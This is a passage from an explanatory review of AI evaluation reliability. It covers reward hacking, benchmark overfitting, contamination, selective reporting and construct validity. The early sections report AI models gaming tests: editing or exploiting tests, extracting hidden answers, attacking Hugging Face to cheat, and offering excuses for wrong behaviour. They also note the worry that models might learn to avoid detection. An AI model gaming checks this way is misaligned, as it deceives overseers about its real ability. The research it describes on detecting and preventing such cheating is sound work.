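A model with a cheating rate of 76% may have a much smaller share of false passes on ordinary tasks, because it has less reason to cheat on tasks it can solve. If a model honestly solves 80% of tasks and cheats its way past the tests on 54% of the rest, about 12% of its passes are false (our arithmetic). This estimate assumes that models treat tasks that are too hard for them like impossible ones, which nobody has shown. Contradictory instructions can also cause honest confusion. In one case, a model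 justified the wrong behaviour as backward compatibility, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

A model judge accepted that justification. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in transcripts, the judges caught 86–89% of it on the short LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. A judge's reliability therefore also depends on the outputs it reads, and detection was worst on the long, complicated changes that people would most like to delegate.

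How much models cheated depended heavily on the set-up:

| Change | Tasks | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 from 92% to 1% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 from 66% to 54% |
| Option to hand a faulty task to a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% |
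| Hidden tests | SWE-bench, both versions | Close to zero |

The option to hand the task over had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop, but it stopped only the models that cheated by editing the tests.

### Counts of cheating in frontier models

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints a June 2025 table from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. The table shows how often runs on one of METR's own tasks involved reward hacking under different wordings of the task. The rate was 80% with the original wording, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the designer likely intended. Every figure in the table is a multiple of five, so METR may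 have made only about 20 runs per wording, and the differences could be chance. Still, no wording brought the rate below 70%. The strict instructions in *ImpossibleBench* may have worked better because they told the model what to do instead of cheating.

For February and March 2026, METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode task set. This figure counts attempted hacks, whether or not they succeeded, and because it covers only an early version of one task set, it doesn't measure the model's general rate of cheating.

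Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero cites an analysis by the coding-tool company Cursor that found they generally do, except for GPT models, but more capable models did less reward hacking on the SpecBench benchmark. There is more agreement that the exploits have become more sophisticated. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. A developer listing the ways to fool a grader will probably look at its code but may not think of the other places where answers are stored.

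### A time horizon that depends on how cheating counts

By June 2026, cheating had made METR's *50% time horizon*, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, almost unusable for a leading model. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it from success rates on a suite of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

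METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on this suite than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, for example, the model extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate depends greatly on how METR treats these runs.

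| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Each row rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done without the exploit. Counting the runs as failures assumes it couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, so the estimate is too low if it sometimes could have. Counting them as successes assumes it always could have. Leaving them out would work if cheating were unrelated to task difficulty, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

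METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The figure of over 270 hours is far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks, and the lowest estimate depends on METR having detected the cheating. METR also believes that cheating rates vary with the prompts in the agent software and the exact wording of the tasks, so the same model might get a different time horizon on a slightly different task suite.

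METR had to rely on other evidence to judge the model. Benchmark scores OpenAI shared and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far beyond the state of the art. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR writes that the review didn't change its conclusions.

A lower rate of detected cheating in a later model wouldn't prove that the model cheats less. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that current models cheat openly, because this suggests that worse tendencies would have been noticed too. If future models show much less of this behaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. The count of cheating runs is itself a proxy, and it may become less reliable if developers train against it.

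### Damage close to the reference policy

A grader may be unsafe even when the policy stays close to its starting point. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a deliberately shallow grader to train Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 16 yes-or-no tasks from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests. The reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer, regardless of whether the answer was correct.

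On 320 held-out examples, accuracy fell from 0.500 (chance level) to 0.072. Nearly all of the drop came from missing answers. The instructions asked for a final line stating yes or no, and the share of responses with a usable final line fell from 90% to 11%. The model answered only about 35 examples, and it got 66% of those right.

The length reward explains much of this. It increased with response length up to about 308 words, more than fit within the 256-token limit. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of tokens, and they suggest repeating the evaluation with a higher limit. In both cases, the policy gained reward in a way that made it useless for the task.

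Accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions was already falling early in the run, from 0.500 after 15 training steps to 0.440 after 30 and 0.333 after 45. The logged KL divergences at these steps were 0.00093, 0.00198 and 0.00725. If the logged values are taken at face value, the proxy stopped tracking accuracy at a KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats.

That reading can't be right if the KL divergence is per response. By Pinsker's inequality, with a KL of 0.00725, the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(KL/2), or 6 percentage points, so a fall of 17 points would have to be mostly sampling noise. The logged values are more likely per token, which is how common training software reports them, though Sahoo and Shenk don't specify the unit. A response of 136 to 256 tokens would then be roughly 1 to 1.9 nats from the reference policy, about as far as best-of-6 to best-of-16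 sampling.

This is still far below the 14 and 18 nats of the final policies in the 2020 summarisation experiments. A policy that differs from the reference only in giving an answer 11% of the time instead of 90% has a divergence of 1.7 nats (our arithmetic). So a small divergence is enough to remove the one line that matters, the answer. A cap of 0.01 nats per response would have protected accuracy but ruled out nearly all improvement.

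The experiment used one model, one random seed and a reward that few developers would choose, so it is weak evidence of how often real graders fail this way. It also included a more realistic check of whether the cited cases looked plausible. All 12 case names that Sahoo and Shenk extracted from the trained model's responses to the 84 questions passed. One name appeared five times, and some others resembled real cases, but only a search in a legal database could establish which cases exist.

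### Real gains from checkable rewards

Verifiable rewards have also produced real improvements, which account for most of the recent interest in them. The best-known example is DeepSeek R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning with a simple rule-based check of its final answers. *NOVER* (2025) credits this approach with impressive performance in mathematics and coding, and cites later work extending it to images and tool-using agents.

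Answer keys work well in mathematics, probably because the answers are hard to guess and the model can't see or edit the key in ordinary training. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, a blind guess is right once in a thousand times, so solving the problem is usually the easiest way to pass. On a yes-or-no question, a guess is right half the time. The near-zero cheating with hidden tests in *ImpossibleBench* fits the same explanation.

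*NOVER* extends the idea to tasks where no program can check the answer, such as creative writing and social reasoning. Each training question has a reference answer, and the reward depends on how probable the model's reasoning makes that answer. Training with this reward raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on seven held-out test sets from 31.1% to 47.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 38.9%, so learning the format and style of the answers can't explain the whole gain. The test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the result doesn't show how far the improvement extends beyond those collections.

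The reward in *NOVER* also differs from the legal one in two ways that probably matter. A response in the wrong format gets no reward, however good its reasoning, so a model can't gain by leaving out the answer. Responses also get extra reward when their reasoning is both better and shorter than the alternatives, which removes the incentive to fill the available space.

A change that helps models solve more tasks can also lead them to cheat more. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit several times and see which tests had failed, the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, while cheating on the conflicting versions rose from 33% to 38%. Some of the three-point gain may also come from cheating, since the models could see and edit the tests on the original tasks too.

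## Benchmarks under repeated use, leakage and selective reporting

A benchmark score can mislead even when the grader marks every answer correctly and no model cheats. A test set is a sample of the tasks people care about. A model's score on it is a fair estimate of performance on all such tasks only if nobody used that sample to choose or train the model. In practice, developers run the same tests after every change, test items end up in training data, and companies choose which results to publish after seeing them.

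### One test set, many models

Suppose a test has n items, drawn at random from all the tasks of interest, and developers fix k models before anyone looks at it. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard guarantee for this case. The chance that at least one of the k scores misses the model's true accuracy by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this chance to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n), so the error is of order √(log k / n). The table shows the values of ε we calculated, in percentage points.

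| Models fixed in advance | Error with 1,000 items | Error with 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 | 3.0 |

Testing a million models instead of one only about doubles the error. But the guarantee fails once developers use earlier scores to choose the next model, because that model then depends on the particular items in the test, a problem called *adaptive overfitting*.

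Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a competition with n hidden yes-or-no labels. A participant submits k random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item. The kept lists agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final list's score then overstates its true accuracy by an amount of order √(k/n), which grows far faster with k than √(log k / n).

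With 4,000 labels and 1,000 random lists, the best single list would score about 52.6%, while the majority vote would score about 61%. With 4,000 lists, they would score about 52.9% and 71% (our arithmetic). All of these submissions would be right half the time on new items.

Few developers would do this on purpose, but keeping only the small changes that raise the score is a milder version of it. In a toy simulation on a personal blog, *train test split* (2025), the best of 24 configurations scored 93% on the test set used to choose it and 91% on fresh data.

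### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish fewer scores. Their *Ladder* mechanism needs a step size η, for example one percentage point, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's accuracy on the hidden labels.
2. Compare it with the best accuracy published so far for that participant.
3. If the new accuracy is higher by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
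4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Suppose a participant's first submission gets 70.4% and the Ladder publishes 70%. The next two get 70.8% and 70.9%, and the participant sees 70% both times. The fourth gets 71.7%, and the Ladder publishes 72%. The participant never learns that the second and third submissions scored slightly higher than the first, so they can't build on differences that may be due to chance.

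With a step of one point, the Ladder can publish only about 100 improvements, and every other submission returns a number the participant already knows. This limits how many models the feedback could lead the participant to submit. Blum and Hardt apply the bound for fixed models to all of these models at once. They prove that the published best score is within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best, however the participant chooses submissions. No method can guarantee an error of a lower order than √(log k / n).

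The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 10,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the theorem bounds the error at about 16 points, compared with 2.3 points for models fixed in advance (our arithmetic). The Ladder did much better in experiments. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size, publishing an improvement only if it exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They ran the majority-vote attack on this version and on the ordinary leaderboard of Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The attack strongly biased Kaggle's scores but had only a small effect on the Ladder's.

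They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality through the Ladder. Its rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences weren't statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting to prevent, so the test mainly shows that the Ladder doesn't harm honest participants.

According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the mechanism needs roughly M times as many labels to reach a given accuracy when a participant has M accounts. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a new attack on the original algorithm and proposes another algorithm that resists the attack better.

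### ImageNet rebuilt

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same public test images for almost ten years, so adaptive overfitting seemed likely. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for it by building new test sets for ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which contains tiny images in ten. For ImageNet, they collected new photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and paid online workers to select those that matched each class, as the original team had done.

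Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed, as these five ImageNet models illustrate.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
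| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7. If later models had owed their scores to tuning on the old images, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones. Sampling error is only about one point for 10,000 images, so it can't explain the drop in scores either.

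Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled candidates to see how much the choice of images matters. The sets differed in how often workers had selected each image as an example of its class.

| Test set | Average selection rate | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original's selection rates | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
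| Rate of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest rates | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The 14-point spread is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks published after AlexNet. So an ImageNet accuracy depends heavily on decisions that few readers of the score know about.

This explanation is incomplete. The original images had an average selection rate of 0.71, so by this measure the matched set was no harder, yet accuracy on it fell by 12 points. Recht and colleagues suspect small differences in how people annotated the images. They also can't rule out that years of tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave their ranking unchanged.

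"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" proposes a simple model of why classifiers can keep their ranking when their accuracy drops on new images. Each classifier has a skill, each image has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's accuracy shifts by the same amount on the *probit* scale, which expresses a percentage as a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. By our arithmetic, a downward shift of 0.34 would lower PNASNet's accuracy from 82.9% to 72.9% and AlexNet's from 56.5% to 43.0%, close to their measured scores on the new images. The model assumes that a change in the test affects all classifiers alike. If the change favours some of them, the ranking can change too.

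It is less clear why so much reuse did so little damage. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may have adopted only clear improvements, as the Ladder does. Another possibility is that the models were too similar for any of them to fit the test set's quirks much better than the rest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, also found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over 100 Kaggle competitions.

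### Hardt's argument that rankings outlast scores

Moritz Hardt, who co-designed the Ladder, builds a general account of benchmarks on results like these in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026). He concludes that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, and that the scores matter less. According to statistical theory, test sets should be locked away, but researchers put them on the internet. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase that also appears in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

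His best evidence comes from a new dataset rather than a rebuilt copy of the same test. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how his group made ImageNot as different from ImageNet as they could, using noisy web images and matching only the size and number of classes. When they trained well-known architectures on it from scratch, the ranking and the relative improvements from one architecture to the next were the same as on ImageNet.

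Developers can use a ranking as a guide, but a regulator can't tell from it whether even the best model is safe to release. Sanmi Koyejo makes this distinction in *Compass and certificate* and warns that Recht and colleagues showed only that rankings can hold on a fresh, harder test, not that they will hold on other benchmarks or under other kinds of change.

Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as stable as those in the ImageNet experiments. He gives two reasons in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that shares the book's title. The ImageNet architectures were all trained on the same data, whereas each language model is trained on a different and usually undisclosed collection. Language-model benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, so models that should be irrelevant can change the order at the top.

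Hardt writes that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders. Our own example shows how this can happen when a benchmark averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 against B's 1.67. Two weaker models are then added, which come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2.0 and B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

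### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are freely available. Researchers call it *contamination* when test items get into the training data. A model can answer those items from memory, so its score on them is weak evidence of how it would do on others.

A small leak can change a ranking. If a model can solve 60% of a test's items without having seen the answers, and it has memorised the answers to a random 10% of the items, it scores 64%. It then ranks above a better model that scores 63% with no leaked items. Developers may not have intended the leak, and outside evaluators usually can't check for one.

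Researchers can look for contamination by writing new items in the style of the old ones and checking whether scores fall. In 2024, the data company Scale AI did this with GSM1k, a set of about a thousand problems modelled on GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while many of the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

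The ImageNet result shows that scores can fall by 12 points without any leak if the new items are slightly harder, so a drop on such tests may not indicate a leak. Comparing models is more informative, because harder items should lower every model's score in a regular way, whereas a leak produces a drop only in models that had seen the old items. GSM1k's uneven drops are therefore better evidence of contamination than a uniform drop of the same size would be.

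### Training on the test's format

A developer can also raise a score without access to the test items, by training on similar questions. In a controlled experiment, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, varied how much of a model's training data came from Chatbot Arena. Users of this website, run by LMArena, enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Raising the share of arena data from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set made from arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

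This can be causal Goodhart, since a high benchmark score usually comes from broad ability, but practice with the test's style and topics raises the score without it. Some of the gain may still be real, because learning what arena users ask and prefer directly helps a company that wants to please people like them. We can't tell from the ArenaHard win rate alone whether the model also got better at anything else.

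Koyejo points out that such training distorts comparisons even though it isn't cheating, citing a 2025 paper by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt. In the Max Planck essay, Hardt compares it to an exam that a worse student passes by preparing more. His solution is to prepare all the models equally by fine-tuning each on the same task-specific data just before the test. Any remaining advantage is then more likely to come from something other than practice. Evaluators don't have to train any model from scratch, but they need permission to fine-tune, which they often lack for the most capable commercial models. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the score reflects its potential on the task rather than the performance of the product people use.

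### Reporting the best of many variants

Even a fresh test gives an inflated result when a developer tries many models and reports only the best. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies, notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test variants privately and choose which scores to make public. They counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately in a single month leading up to the release of Llama 4.

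This amounts to best-of-n selection among whole models instead of outputs. Suppose, for illustration, that 27 variants are equally good and each arena rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. If the variants also differ in true strength, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will appear about 28 points better than the average variant but will really be about 14 points better. Half of the apparent gain is therefore real, and the public benefits from it if the company releases that variant. The other half is luck and should fade if the arena re-estimates the rating from new votes.

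Singh and colleagues report that simulations and a real trial, in which they submitted their own private variants, confirmed that choosing the best variant inflates ratings. They also note that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the company sells. If it isn't, even the half of the gain that reflects real improvement doesn't reach users.

Private testing also gives providers data, because they receive the user's prompt in every comparison. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7%. Together with the ArenaHard experiment, this suggests that the companies at the top of the leaderboard also had the best data for keeping their position.

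The arena had also quietly retired 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model like the one used for reward models. It compares two models that were never matched directly by using their results against shared opponents. Models retired at different times may have faced different opponents and different kinds of prompt, which makes the comparison less reliable.

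Many of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. They therefore have an interest in the outcome, though the counts of variants and retired models depend little on interpretation. They say their questions partly prompted the arena's operators to publish a policy in December 2024 promising consistent sampling, but that they still saw disparities afterwards.

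Anastasios Angelopoulos, the arena's co-founder and CEO, argues on the podcast Frontier Systems that it is structurally impossible for companies to game the arena because new users constantly supply new questions. This general defence doesn't address the paper's specific charges. New questions protect well against memorisation, since nobody can memorise a prompt that a user hasn't written yet. They protect less well against training on arena data, because future prompts will resemble past ones. They don't prevent the inflation that comes from choosing among private variants, which is caused by chance in the votes.

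Developers can report selectively without the help of a leaderboard's operators, by choosing which benchmarks to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, observe that claims about the state of the art now come mostly from press releases and company blog posts, in which developers highlight a selection of benchmarks. If two models are equally good and differ only by chance on ten benchmarks, each will lead on about five. Each developer can then publish only the benchmarks on which its own model leads.

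### Private, rotating and fresh test sets

*Private test sets* keep items out of public training data, but they don't stop developers from learning about the test set from their scores. The majority-vote attack, for example, works on labels that the participant never sees. Kaggle keeps back a second part of the test set, which it uses only for the final ranking after the competition closes, and limits how often teams can submit. Results from over 100 competitions suggest that such measures are usually enough when the organiser enforces them. A leaderboard that lets one company enter under many private names loses much of this protection, for the same reason that multiple accounts weaken the Ladder.

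Keeping a benchmark private also creates problems. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines private evaluators as organisations that hide some or all of the evaluation process, and it counts Chatbot Arena and Scale AI among them. Outsiders can't check a hidden test for broken items or see whether the organisation treated every developer alike. The items may not stay hidden either, because the evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers if the model runs only there.

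*Rotating test sets* replace old items with new ones. According to *train test split*, this has worked well in companies, where new data continually enter the test set and old data move into the training set. A refreshed test stays relevant as long as conditions change only modestly. In *dynamic benchmarks*, people write new items specifically to defeat the current best models. The test is meant to get harder as the models improve, but Hardt's group proved that progress under such a scheme can stall after a few rounds.

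*Freshly written test sets* offer the strongest protection against leaks, but only the first time they are used. After that, the scores can influence the developer's next model, and the items can enter training data if they are made public. Good items are also expensive to write, so fresh sets tend to be small. At an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points for a set of 100 items and 2.5 points for a set of 1,000 (our arithmetic). Sets of this size can expose a model that memorised much of the old test, but they would probably miss a leak that raised scores by only one or two points, which is often the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

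None of these measures prevents a company from testing many variants and publishing one. To address this, Singh and colleagues recommend that the arena publish every score permanently and limit each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time. By the same arithmetic, the best of three equally good variants would be rated about 8 points too high, compared with 20 for the best of 27. Publishing every score would let readers see how many variants were tested and discount the top score accordingly, though it wouldn't make the ratings more precise.

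## What a benchmark score says about ability

A private, fresh and fairly reported test can still measure the wrong thing. A benchmark has construct validity if its score reflects the ability it is named for. This matters most when people use the score to draw conclusions about work that the test doesn't include.

### A bias test that careful readers pass

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is a multiple-choice test of whether language models rely on social stereotypes. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. It can choose John, Maria or "not answerable". The last option is correct, because the passage contains nothing about anyone's strength.

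Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist, and his doctoral student Sang Truong use BBQ as their example of a flawed test. In an article on the Italian news site TecnoAndroid, Koyejo objects that a prejudiced model can notice the trick, choose the neutral answer and pass, while an unprejudiced model that misses the trick fails and looks biased. Suppose one model notices the trick 95% of the time and otherwise picks the stereotype. Another notices it 70% of the time and otherwise picks a person at random. The first scores 95% and the second 70%, although only the first is prejudiced.

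Psychologists have two checks for this kind of problem. *Convergent validity* means scores on a test agree with scores on other tests of the same thing. *Discriminant validity* means they agree less with scores on tests of different things. If BBQ measures bias, models' scores on it should agree with their scores on other bias tests, and agree less with their scores on reasoning tests.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

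*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks on a large scale. The paper is on the programme of the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026.

Desai and colleagues tested 53 language models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, using at most 1,000 questions from each. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which the ranking seemed to depend on how well models followed the answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48, they computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two benchmarks rank the models identically and −1 if they rank them in reverse order.

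The capability benchmarks passed the first check because those with the same label consistently ranked models similarly. Many safety benchmarks failed it. For refusal, safety detection and bias, correlations between tests with the same label were often close to zero or negative. Two developers who pick different refusal benchmarks may therefore disagree about which model is safer.

The capability benchmarks did badly on the second check. The ranking from a reasoning benchmark often agreed as closely with the ranking from a knowledge benchmark as with the ranking from another reasoning benchmark. Only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities.

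Desai and colleagues also compared answers to individual questions, using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. Its simplest version assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty. It converts the difference between ability and difficulty into the probability of a correct answer, using the formula that the Bradley–Terry model applies to two rewards.

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then tested how well each version predicted held-out answers, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the separate abilities predict no better, the two benchmarks probably measure the same thing.

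| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Over-refusal tests penalise models for refusing harmless requests. Desai and colleagues treat the large figure in the last row as a success, because the makers of these tests wanted to measure something that refusal tests miss. But models that score well on one kind of test tend to score badly on the other, which would also happen if both measured general caution, with one rewarding it and the other penalising it. Either way, a single ability that raises both scores would explain the results poorly.

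A test's format mattered at least as much as its subject. BBQ's gender questions and race questions ranked models more similarly than two different benchmarks' gender questions did. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted a high correlation about twice as strongly as sharing a label. When the analysis divided formats only into model-judged and all others, sharing a label no longer predicted higher correlations. These scores may therefore partly measure how well a model's style suits the judge.

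Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher for the reasoning benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). *BenchMIRT*, an Allen Institute for AI analysis of 100 models and 16 benchmarks, also found that BBQ aligned much more strongly with general reasoning than with safety. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often report accuracy, which is often the only bias result they publish with a new commercial model.

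Better ability can also lower a score. In DecodingTrust-Fair, models predict from a list of attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the benchmark penalises differences in these predictions between races and sexes. A model with more knowledge of real income inequality may show larger differences and so score lower.

The study by Desai and colleagues covers only automatically scored, single-turn tests, and its method can't distinguish a bad test from a concept with several real parts. For example, two bias benchmarks may disagree because they correctly measure different kinds of bias. The study also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which raises correlations between capability tests whatever their subject. However, the findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

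Many benchmarks define what they measure only vaguely, which makes these results harder to interpret. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. According to Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, roughly one in two of these benchmarks tested for something abstract, like harmlessness or reasoning, but gave no clear definition of it. Without a definition of reasoning, nobody can show that a benchmark fails to measure it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), which draws on about 100 earlier critiques, also lists construct validity among the systemic problems.

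### The common factor behind many scores

Models' scores on knowledge tests and reasoning tests tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to measure reasoning alone. This pattern is also the best evidence that benchmark scores reflect something broader than the questions in the test. If models that do well on one capability test usually do well on others with different questions, a score on the first helps predict scores on the rest.

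*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the simplest model of such agreement. In this *latent factor model*, each benchmark score is a mixture of one shared ability F and something particular to that benchmark:

score on benchmark i = λᵢ · F + eᵢ

If the scores and F are scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and the leftovers e are unrelated, the loading λᵢ is the benchmark's correlation with F, and two benchmarks correlate at λᵢ · λⱼ. Suppose every loading is 0.8. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.64. The average of four benchmarks correlates with F at 0.94, and the average of ten at 0.97 (our arithmetic), because the leftovers partly cancel. This is a good reason to trust an average over varied tests more than any one of them.

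Real results are only slightly more complicated than a single factor would produce. Ai2 ran its method on answers to more than 34,000 questions, without including information about what any benchmark was for. The method found two main dimensions, which matched general reasoning and safety, and found the same two whenever Ai2 repeated the analysis.

The second conference paper, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found a single dominant factor within safety. It tested 61 configurations of models from five families on harmful requests in ten languages. A model that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others too. The first paper found weak agreement between safety benchmarks, and the difference probably comes from the method. Its 39 safety benchmarks differed in format, judge and definition, whereas the second paper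 took every request from one dataset and used one model to judge every response.

The same paper tests prediction more directly, using a statistical model that separates how robust a model is from how hard a request is, how hard a language is, and how much harder that request becomes in that language. It predicted held-back responses with an AUC of 0.94, or 0.875 when the researchers held back an entire language, so a model's behaviour in nine languages is a good guide to its behaviour in the tenth. General expectations about languages were less reliable. Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, although TecnoAndroid's account of the paper stresses that defences weaken outside English. Sixteen of the 22 were versions of Grok, so this result depends heavily on one family.

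A common factor also separates very different models much better than similar ones. The open models in Desai and colleagues' sample ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test would rank the extremes correctly. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 over such a range, the correlation drops to about 0.41 among models whose scores on the first vary only a third as much (our arithmetic, assuming a linear relationship with constant scatter). Published correlations over all models therefore usually overstate how closely two benchmarks agree on the leading models a buyer is choosing between.

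A common factor can also reflect defects that the tests share. If every test in a collection uses multiple choice, skill at multiple choice becomes part of F. So a common factor shows that a score predicts results on similar tests, but we need separate evidence that it predicts performance on other kinds of work.

### Faulty questions at the top of the scale

Even a benchmark with good construct validity stops being informative at some score if some of its questions are faulty. Suppose a share f of the questions reject correct answers. If a model solves a share a of the sound questions and passes a share b of the faulty ones, its score is

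(1 − f) · a + f · b

If 5% of the answer key is wrong (f = 5%), a model that always gives the right answer scores 95%. A model can only score higher by matching some of the key's wrong answers, through luck, memory or making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. Score differences above 95% therefore carry no information about ability.

If 5% of a benchmark's questions have faulty reference answers, a weaker model can outrank a stronger one. A model that solves 99% of the sound questions and matches none of the faulty answers scores 94.1%, while one that solves only 97% of the sound questions but has memorised 60% of the faulty answers scores 95.2%. Faulty questions also make progress look smaller. If a developer halves a model's true error rate from 2% to 1%, the measured error rate falls by only about 14%, from 6.9% to 5.95%.

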